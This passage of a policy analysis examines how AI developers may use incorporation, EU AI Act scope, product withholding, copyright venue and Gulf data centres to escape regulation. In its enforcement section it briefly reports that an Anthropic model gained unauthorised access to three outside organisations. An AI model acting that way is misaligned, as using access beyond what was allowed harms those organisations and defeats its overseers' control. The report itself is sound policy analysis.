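Leaving Delaware can weaken shareholders' power to punish a board for neglecting safety. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had allegedly set up no system to monitor food safety. A shareholder could bring a similar case against an AI developer whose board never asked about dangerous capabilities. At SpaceX, the shareholder would first need 3% of the shares and would then have to show fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law, so carelessness would probably not be enough.

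The loss to safety is limited. Shareholder lawsuits of this kind are hard to win in Delaware too, and they concern harm to the company, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. Shareholders may also prefer a faster release to a safer one. But lawsuits bring out documents about what directors knew, so Texas's limits on access to emails could matter even in cases that would not have won damages.

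Company law also sets public-benefit duties. A Delaware public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' interests against its stated benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can enforce that duty, but in a listed company a stake of $2 million is enough. Nevada and Texas have their own versions, so a developer that moved there could keep a public purpose while changing who can enforce it. It could also drop the purpose without moving. xAI started as a Nevada public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's lawyers still described it as one in May 2025, a year after it had reportedly given up the status.

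The kind of attorney-general oversight OpenAI accepted depends on its nonprofit. SpaceX has no charity above it, so it had no such oversight to lose when it left Delaware. OpenAI's memorandum with California requires notice before its headquarters leaves the state, but doesn't expressly mention reincorporating in Nevada or Texas. Reincorporation would require notice if it altered the mission or weakened the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, but otherwise might not. However, OpenAI has also promised Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance, which would almost certainly include a new state of incorporation.

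## Threats to leave Europe and products withheld from it

Reincorporating doesn't change a developer's duties in Europe either, because whether the EU's AI Act applies depends mainly on where companies offer and use AI. American developers do little of their training in the EU, so they have few operations there to move. Their main threat is to stop selling there. OpenAI's chief executive raised that possibility in May 2023 and dropped it two days later. Meta went further and withheld several models from European companies.

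### How the Act reaches foreign developers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers foreign developers if they offer a model or system in the EU, put a system into service there, or use a system through an office there. It also covers them if people in the EU use the output of a system run abroad.

The output rule covers AI systems but does not mention models. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system once somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Most of the duties written for frontier developers concern models and start when the developer places the model on the market, so the output rule may not be enough to trigger them.

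Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The European Commission lists examples in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), including a download, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app and a programming interface that connects other companies' software to the model. None of these examples depends on where the servers are.

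Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a foreign developer must appoint an EU representative before putting its model on the EU market. The representative must show its mandate on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on models. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware from intruders, and report serious incidents without undue delay (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). If a developer disputes that its model poses systemic risk, the duties still apply while the Commission considers the dispute, and its argument can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add.

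Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and it couldn't lower that limit by booking its European sales in another country.

Estimates of compliance costs vary too widely to compare usefully with these fines. Yew and colleagues cite one estimate of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and another of up to 17% of development costs, which would be €170 million for a model that cost €1 billion to develop.

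They also describe a way to exploit the output rule. A company could use AI outside the EU to label the speech, images and sounds in a video, merge the labels with ordinary software, and send only the final label to a search engine in Europe. It could then argue that Europeans were using the output of ordinary software. This might help a company that sells video search, but not one that sells a chatbot, because a chatbot's customers pay for the AI's output itself.

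### Models used only in offices abroad

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical Californian developer, trains a powerful model and never releases it, but its researchers in San Francisco use it to write code and design the next model. It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the treatment of internal use an open question.

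On a plain reading of Article 2, Larkfield is outside the Act. It has placed nothing on the EU market. The Act also covers "putting into service" an AI system, which includes a company's own use, but the definition requires that use to be "in the Union". If nobody in Europe uses the model or its output, none of the three grounds applies.

Recital 97 makes this less clear. It exempts a developer's own model from the model duties if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A frontier developer's best internal model would normally pose systemic risk, so that sentence could cancel the exemption for it. However, a recital can only help to interpret the articles, so it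 probably can't extend the Act to a model with no connection to the EU.

A second uncertainty concerns internal work that supports a product. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market when a developer uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". If the unreleased model writes much of the code for the chatbot that Larkfield sells in Germany, that work might count as essential. The guidelines don't define "essential" or state whether the third parties have to be in the EU, although they do specify this for people whose rights are affected.

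Larkfield might also send the model's research results to its staff in Dublin. Pistillo argues that the output rule could then apply even though the system runs in California. That rule would cover the system, but the duties on models might still not apply. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which, for the developer's own use, means using the system in the EU. If the Dublin staff used the model directly, Larkfield would find it much harder to deny that the model duties applied.

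Larkfield could claim an exemption for systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which separates scientific experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. By that analogy, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but one that helps build Larkfield's next commercial model would not. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive, because the AI Act doesn't define scientific research, and the term is broad enough under EU privacy law to include privately funded work.

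The uncertainty matters less for a model that the developer later sells in Europe. Pistillo notes that the systemic-risk duties apply throughout the life of a covered model, including development before release. To avoid them, a developer would have to keep its strongest model inside the company, or at least outside Europe, and sell Europeans something else. California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, so on this point the milder Californian law may reach further than the EU's.

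### Altman's remark

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy before anyone at the company talked about leaving Europe. Acting under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The AI Act was still a draft at the time.

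On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He worried that the draft might class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk, which would have brought much heavier duties. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, compared this to blackmail. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave", a phrase the company repeated about California in 2025. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September and later opened others in Europe.

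Altman's threat to leave Europe was conditional and part of a longer lobbying effort. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that a general-purpose model was not in itself high-risk. The final Act put such models in a separate category with lighter duties, close to what the company had asked for. Altman withdrew his threat after two days, so it is unlikely to explain that result. France, Germany and Italy pressed for lighter rules on these models in November 2023, when European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha also stood to benefit.

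### Meta's multimodal models

Meta did withhold products from Europe. In June 2024 it paused a plan to train its AI on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users, at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. A month later it announced that it would release a version of Llama, its family of downloadable models, that could process images as well as text. It said it would not release this multimodal version in the EU, and blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

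Meta's complaint was mainly about privacy law. The company planned to release the model in Britain, which had kept nearly the same privacy rules after leaving the EU. It therefore seems to have objected less to the text of the GDPR than to how long EU regulators were taking to decide how the law applied to AI training.

Meta's other releases also suggest that the AI Act was not its main reason for withholding models from Europe. In July 2024 it released its largest text model, Llama 3.1 405B, in Europe. Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The multimodal models that Meta withheld two months later were much smaller and probably below the threshold. A company trying to avoid the Act's strictest duties would have withheld the larger model and released the smaller ones.

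The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave no rights to its multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. Europeans could still use the text-only models and products that others had built with the multimodal ones. Every model in the Llama 4 family, released in April 2025, was multimodal, so the same restriction covered all of them. The licence did not allow a bank based in Frankfurt to run Llama 4 on its own servers, but the bank could buy a service that an American company had built with it.

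The licence's exception for finished products may make it less effective at keeping Meta outside the AI Act. According to the Commission's guidelines, a developer can avoid being treated as a model's provider when another company brings the model into the EU inside a product, but only if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including for products intended for sale there. Meta's licence lets Europeans use such products, so Meta might still count as the model's provider if an American company sold one in Germany. If Meta had forbidden this too, the company selling the product would have been responsible instead.

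### How long Europeans waited

Developers eventually launched most of the other products they had held back from the EU. The delays below run from each product's first public launch, usually in the United States, to its EU launch.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 16 weeks | GDPR |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None named |
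| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Mainly GDPR |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | 4 weeks | None named |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 12 weeks | None named |

Apple argued that the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms, could compromise users' privacy and security by requiring platforms to make their products work with those of rivals. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator complained that it had not received enough information about the chatbot.

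All six products reached the EU before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so those duties can't have made any of the launches unlawful. The Act could still have influenced launch plans, since companies prepare for new laws and its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025. But Sora also arrived late in Britain and Switzerland, neither of which had an equivalent of the AI Act.

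These figures are only a rough guide to how much European regulation restricts access to AI products. Companies also stagger launches because they are short of computing capacity or need to translate a product, and three of the six delays had no official legal explanation. But the figures cover only products that eventually arrived, so they understate what Europeans missed. They leave out the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, for example, whose licence still excludes European companies.

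In June 2026, an order from the American government cut off European users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. It was the most abrupt loss of access that year, and it was unrelated to EU law. A developer's home government, as well as the developer itself, can decide to withhold a product.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out model developers' duties in general terms. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a more detailed voluntary code, with three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that don't sign need to demonstrate compliance in another way, so refusing the code does not exempt them from the Act.

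The Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list.

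In July 2025, four months after bringing its assistant to Europe, Meta announced that it would not sign the code of practice. It argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the American government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. It also reports that signatories were expected to receive less scrutiny and smaller fines. These expected benefits gave companies a reason to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence that they welcomed the rules. But the signatures show that most of the leading American developers preferred preparing to comply over leaving.

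xAI's choice shows which rules it was willing to accept. It took on the commitments about catastrophic risk, which are the ones most likely to affect a frontier model's development, and rejected those on transparency and copyright. The Act's own copyright provisions, including a recital that tries to cover training done abroad, are another possible source of arbitrage.

### Enforcement since August 2026

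For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not enforce the duties on models. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Because the Commission can restrict a model, a company can't simply pay the fines and continue to do business as before in Europe.

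The Commission has few people to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and has to examine companies with far more staff and computing power. National authorities, which enforce many of the Act's other rules, were behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

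The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients, with one set of questions on safety and another on copyright and transparency. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* confirms both subjects but not the number.

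In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links the requests to two incidents from the summer, the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

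Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI's models were still in internal testing, so whether the Act applies to unreleased models is now a practical question. Article 2 doesn't list harm in Europe as a separate ground for regulating a foreign developer. The Commission would have an easier case if OpenAI later released the same models in the EU, since it could then rely on the duties that apply throughout a model's life. A ruling that the Act doesn't cover internal testing would give developers a reason to keep their most dangerous work out of Europe, even if they continued to sell there.

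No frontier developer appears to have withdrawn from the EU in the four months since enforcement began. That is a short time, and a request for information is the mildest of the Commission's new powers. The first order to restrict a model, or the first large fine, would be a much better test of whether companies would rather comply or leave.

### Who bears the cost of withholding

Companies that withhold products from Europe have so far moved very little development. Meta kept Llama 4 from European companies by adding a clause to its licence, without having to relocate any researchers or data centres. Even if the American developers withdrew completely, Europe would lose few training runs, although the developers would lose their European sales and their customers there would lose the products.

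Some of those customers could find substitutes. Mistral, for example, released its own downloadable model for images and text two weeks before Meta released Llama 3.2. The loss would be greater if several leading developers withheld their best models at once, because European companies would then have to compete with American rivals that used better tools. A threat to withhold products can therefore put pressure on the EU even if the developer doesn't threaten to relocate.

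Withholding a model from Europe also does little for safety. If the model is dangerous, Europeans may be less protected than if the developer had sold it there, because Article 55 would then have required the developer to assess and reduce the risk.

### Whether the EU softened its rules

The EU has weakened its plans for regulating AI since 2023. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, and from August 2028 to systems built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

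Constantin notes that the Omnibus left alone the systemic-risk rules for frontier models, which most directly affect OpenAI, Meta and their competitors. If threats to leave had been the main cause of the retreat, the Commission would more likely have started with those rules. The relief went largely to the many companies, including European ones, that build or use AI in areas such as recruitment and medicine.

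Those companies had other arguments for a delay. The technical standards that were supposed to explain the high-risk duties were late, and European governments were increasingly worried about weak growth. The American government was also pressing the EU to relax its technology laws. Withheld products may have strengthened the case for delay by giving critics a visible drawback to point to, but there is no good evidence that any particular threat or delayed launch changed the law. The EU still faces pressure both to weaken the rules and to apply them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

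## Copyright rules and the place of training

Copyright is the clearest example of a rule on training that applies by location. Whether a developer may copy books, songs or photographs to train a model depends on the law of the country where the copying takes place, and these laws differ widely. A developer can come under a different law by renting servers in another country, without moving its researchers.

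### Where the copying happens

The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) describes how Stable Diffusion, an image generator released by the British company Stability AI, was trained. The training data came from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web links with captions but no pictures, which a German non-profit had compiled. According to Stability, the training process downloaded each picture to storage on a cluster of Amazon servers, then copied it briefly into the memory of the chips that trained the model. Both steps make copies at the data centre, wherever the engineer who starts the job is.

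International copyright treaties leave each country to apply its own law to copying on its territory. EU courts similarly apply the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. The law firm Peterka Partners points out that this would probably be American law if the claim concerns training on American servers.

| Place | Main rule | What a commercial developer may copy for training | Main limits |
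|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Copyright Act, Article 30-4 | Any work, if the purpose is not for people to enjoy what it expresses | No unreasonable harm to the owner's interests |
| Singapore | Copyright Act 2021, section 244 | Any work it can lawfully access | It may share the copies only for narrow purposes, such as checking results |
| EU | 2019 copyright directive, Article 4 | Any work it can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out | For works online, the opt-out should be machine-readable |
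| United Kingdom | Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, section 29A | Nothing, because the exception covers only non-commercial research | It needs a licence or another exception |
| United States | Fair use | Whatever a court finds fair after weighing four factors | Depends on the facts, including harm to the market for the work |

Japan and Singapore offer developers the most certainty. Copyright owners there can't opt out of having their works used for training, as they can in the EU, and Singapore also overrides contract terms that forbid such copying. In Europe, an opt-out may be hard to dismiss on technical grounds because, as Keller observes in *GEMA v OpenAI*, courts are increasingly flexible about what counts as machine-readable.

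American law is harder to predict. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its permanent library of pirated books was not, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. Two days after that ruling, another judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, but warned that training without permission would often be illegal because a model's output could flood the market for the originals. Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* notes that Britain has no equivalent of fair use. Commercial developers therefore have the least freedom there to train on copyrighted work without permission.

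### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability in London in January 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Shortly before closing arguments in 2025, Getty dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls this fact fatal to Getty's main copyright claims, even though Stability was a British company with developers in Britain.

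No English court has therefore decided whether training a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed works infringes copyright. The judge, Joanna Smith, didn't have to decide where the training had taken place either. In December she dismissed the abandoned claims, but the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) shows that she had the order record how they ended, so that nobody could later argue that she had ruled on them.

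Getty still had a claim about importing the model. British law forbids a business from importing or distributing an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". The term includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) describes the claim as a novel attempt to get round the territorial limits of copyright.

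The judge rejected Stability's argument that an "article" had to be a physical object, holding that an electronic copy stored in the cloud can be one. But she also held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point. In a 2004 case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy, and Getty accepted that they stored none of its pictures. Getty's lawyer warned that companies could copy works abroad and then import the results. The judge replied that Parliament couldn't have meant the rule to cover a model that is not itself a copy.

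She let Getty appeal on this point because reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the Court of Appeal hearing, which was due in November 2026. Her interpretation stands unless that court overturns it.

A win for Getty would affect some developers much more than others. Lewis Silkin thinks it could have made every generative model trained on unlicensed works an infringing copy when somebody downloads it in Britain. That would be serious for companies such as Meta and Mistral, which release weights for download. But the judge found that customers who use a model on foreign servers don't import it, and Getty accepted this. So OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to models they host themselves, could keep training and hosting models abroad while serving British customers.

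### Lyrics inside a model

A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich ruled differently in a case about ChatGPT. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that simple prompts, such as a request for a song's chorus, produced the lyrics almost word for word. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that memorised text is a copy. It held that the EU's text-mining exception lets a developer assemble a training dataset but doesn't cover copies that training leaves in the model.

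The English and German decisions conflict less than they seem to. Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion stored no copies, while GEMA offered evidence that OpenAI's models did. An English judge who saw similar evidence might accept that a model was an infringing copy.

The Munich ruling also reduces what developers gain by training abroad, because a memorised copy exists wherever the developer stores the model. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could comply with that part of the order by serving Germans from servers elsewhere. It would still have to stop ChatGPT from producing the lyrics for them, but it might do that with a filter, without changing how or where it trains. The case is now before a higher court in Munich.

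In the EU, a model's outputs may be a firmer basis for copyright claims than its training. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot produces infringing responses.

### Foreign courts and American training

In July 2026 the same Munich court tried to control training in the United States. GEMA had sued Suno, an American music generator, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno* reports that the judges spent almost ten pages on American fair use, decided that it didn't protect Suno, and ordered the company to stop copying the songs for training in the United States.

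TechnoLlama doubts that an American court would enforce this order, and it may not last in Germany either. The judgment isn't final, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* explains that the court based its jurisdiction over the American training on a German statute that helps collecting societies but not publishers or record labels.

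Even if the ruling survives, the place of training will matter. The Munich judges claimed jurisdiction over copying in the United States, but they applied American law to it. If Suno had trained in Tokyo, the judges would presumably have had to consider Japan's exception instead.

OpenAI also used the place of training as a defence when the news agency ANI sued it in Delhi. It argued that Indian courts had no authority over training done on foreign servers, and cited the Getty litigation in support, as Mondaq reports. Conventus Law's *Delhi High Court examines fair dealing in generative AI training* explains that the judge rejected the argument because ANI has its main office in Delhi. In an interim ruling in July 2026, however, the court found that the training had not infringed ANI's copyright, according to the European Commission's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI’s Copyright Claims Against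 OpenAI* (2026).

### Recital 106

If copyright law stops at the border, a developer can train in Virginia on works whose European owners have opted out, then sell the model in Paris. The EU's AI Act tries to close this gap by regulating access to the EU market. Article 53 requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting opt-outs. The article doesn't mention where the training took place, but Recital 106 says the duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training occur. The recital's stated aim is to stop developers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

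Critics object that EU copyright law doesn't apply to copying in Virginia, so a policy of complying with it requires nothing there. They add that a recital can't create a duty that the articles lack. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and can't justify departing from an act's provisions.

Defenders of the recital reply that Article 53 sets a condition for selling a model and does not change where copyright law applies. A developer's web crawler can detect and obey a European opt-out from anywhere, and nothing in the article limits the duty to training in Europe. The recital therefore explains the article without contradicting it. This seems the better reading, but the reference to complying with "Union law" gives critics a serious argument, and the Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

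Even on the defenders' reading, a photographer could not use the recital to sue over copying in Virginia. Enforcement would fall to the European Commission. Complying with the AI Act also does not protect a developer from a copyright claim, as Reed Smith notes in its account of the Suno case.

The duty could have a large effect outside Europe if the Commission enforces it. Because the duty affects which data a developer trains on, the developer would have to respect European opt-outs in the model it sells everywhere, pay to train a second model, or withhold its model from Europe.

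### What developers told the British government

In a December 2024 consultation paper, the British government proposed letting commercial developers copy works for training unless the owners opted out, much as the EU does. It said unclear law was the reason leading developers did not train their models in Britain, and that small British companies couldn't easily train abroad.

The largest developers wanted more than the government offered. In its response, OpenAI asked for a broad exception and warned that opt-outs had proved difficult to implement elsewhere. It presented the choice as a chance for Britain to attract AI investment. Google warned in its response that excessive transparency requirements could damage the country's competitiveness. Both companies would benefit from looser rules, and their arguments were about future investment. Neither appears to have identified a training run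 that it had moved out of Britain because of copyright.

Some members of Parliament wanted a rule closer to Recital 106. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted to make developers with links to Britain comply with British copyright law wherever they trained their models. The government had the clause removed, and the final Act required ministers only to publish reports on the subject. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

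British law on commercial training has not changed since 2014, when Parliament created the exception for non-commercial research. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons warns that developers can avoid British copyright law by copying works abroad. Google still argues that the law "puts a ceiling on the sophistication" of British AI, according to a headline in NewsNow's *Copyright Law news*.

### Whether copyright has moved any training

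There is no good public evidence that a frontier developer chose a training site because of copyright law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, while most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. These facts fit the British government's claim that copyright law keeps training out of Britain, but Google would probably train where it has the most chips even if British law were as permissive as Japan's.

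Japan and Singapore offer a better test of whether copyright affects where developers train. If the effect were strong, the lawsuits in American courts should have pushed some large training runs to those countries. Instead, the American share of new AI compute rose in early 2026, and Anthropic expanded its American computing contracts after its settlement. The settlement is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it concerned pirated books, and Anthropic could avoid the same problem in future by buying them.

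Stability is the clearest case of a developer that benefited from training abroad, but it is doubtful that it trained there for that reason. Its staff were worried about copyright, and in an internal chat from June 2022 they discussed removing watermarks from the data and predicted "a ton of noise" from people whose work they had used. But the messages that the judge quoted as evidence of what Stability knew contain nothing about where to put the servers. Stability rented its computing power from Amazon, and the researchers who used it for the first version worked in Germany. It might well have trained in the same place even if copyright law had been identical everywhere. If so, its choice wasn't regulatory arbitrage, although it gained the same protection.

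Copyright may still affect where developers put their next sites. A developer that already rented servers in both Britain and Ireland could move a single training run to Ireland at little cost, so even a modest British licensing bill would be a reason to do so. Britain has few large training runs, so the main effect of its strict law is probably to deter new ones.

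## Data centres in the Gulf

Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, is the largest test so far of whether an American developer can move compute abroad. The site depends on American chips, so OpenAI and its partners needed the US government's permission, and the conditions for getting it have changed several times.

### Limits on exporting chips

Since October 2023, American companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Officials feared that buyers there would pass the chips on to China or give China access to them.

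A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader measure, the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost nothing. Every other country, including the two Gulf states, was limited to importing about 50,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 unless the buyer won special approval.

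The rule also required an approved American company to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States. The company could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, had owned a million H100-equivalents, it could have placed at most 70,000 of them in the Emirates. An approved Emirati company could have had a separate allowance of about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Few rules have restricted relocation so directly, and the limits applied whether a company was seeking cheap electricity or avoiding a safety law.

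On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule and not enforce it. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement, but officials apply it only to certain restricted destinations and to companies whose ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that such companies need a licence wherever they want the chips, so a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by building in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates were also a restricted destination, so OpenAI's partners still had to apply for licences in 2025.

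### What the two governments agreed

On 15 May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres on a 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest outside the United States. Its compute is for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments promised to strengthen checks on customers.

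Stargate UAE will take up the first gigawatt. Khazna, a subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42, is building it, and TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. OpenAI would therefore be a tenant of G42, just as it is a tenant at most of its American sites. G42 is unusually close to the government, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls it, is the national security adviser and the president's brother.

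Under the preliminary agreement, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. According to press reports from May 2025, a fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. G42's share would be up to 100,000 chips a year, which is consistent with the number Epoch AI thinks G42, Oracle or both can acquire for the site.

In return, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* links that investment to an earlier Emirati commitment to put $1.4 trillion into the American economy.

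G42 had already started to distance itself from China. It removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a board seat in April 2024, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. In November 2025 the US government cleared G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 systems. By February 2026, G42 was building a monitoring system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its Emirati clusters in breach of export rules.

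### Licence-free chips with an expiry date

In July 2026 the Commerce Department exempted a list of buyers in the Emirates from the licence requirement for chips. The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42, G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Buyers not on the list, including Anthropic, still need a licence, but a company operating in the Emirates can ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The rule sets no yearly limit on the number of chips.

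Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) warn exporters in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the exemption applies only if the purchaser, the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other restrictions on what buyers do with the chips still apply.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must either "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define, or apply again. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that setting up a new company in the United States is another option. G42 declined to comment.

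If G42 merely put an American holding company on top of the same business, that would be regulatory arbitrage as legal scholars use the term, because the chips, staff and customers would stay in Abu Dhabi while a lighter export rule applied. A sale to an American majority owner would be different, because control would change hands. In either case, a foreign company would be moving its legal seat towards the United States to get better treatment.

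### Whether the first phase is running

Epoch AI estimates the site's growth from satellite images, company announcements and the supply of chips.

| Stage | Projected date | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | December 2026 | 200 megawatts | 253,000 | $7.6 billion |
| Whole cluster | January 2028 | 1 gigawatt | 2,021,000 | $37.9 billion |

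Epoch AI's update of 18 November 2026 still listed the site as under construction, with no working compute. But its newest detailed satellite image was a year old and showed two partly built buildings. The December date is therefore a projection based on the buildings' progress in 2025 and on a similar data centre in another emirate, Ajman, that is running more than a year late.

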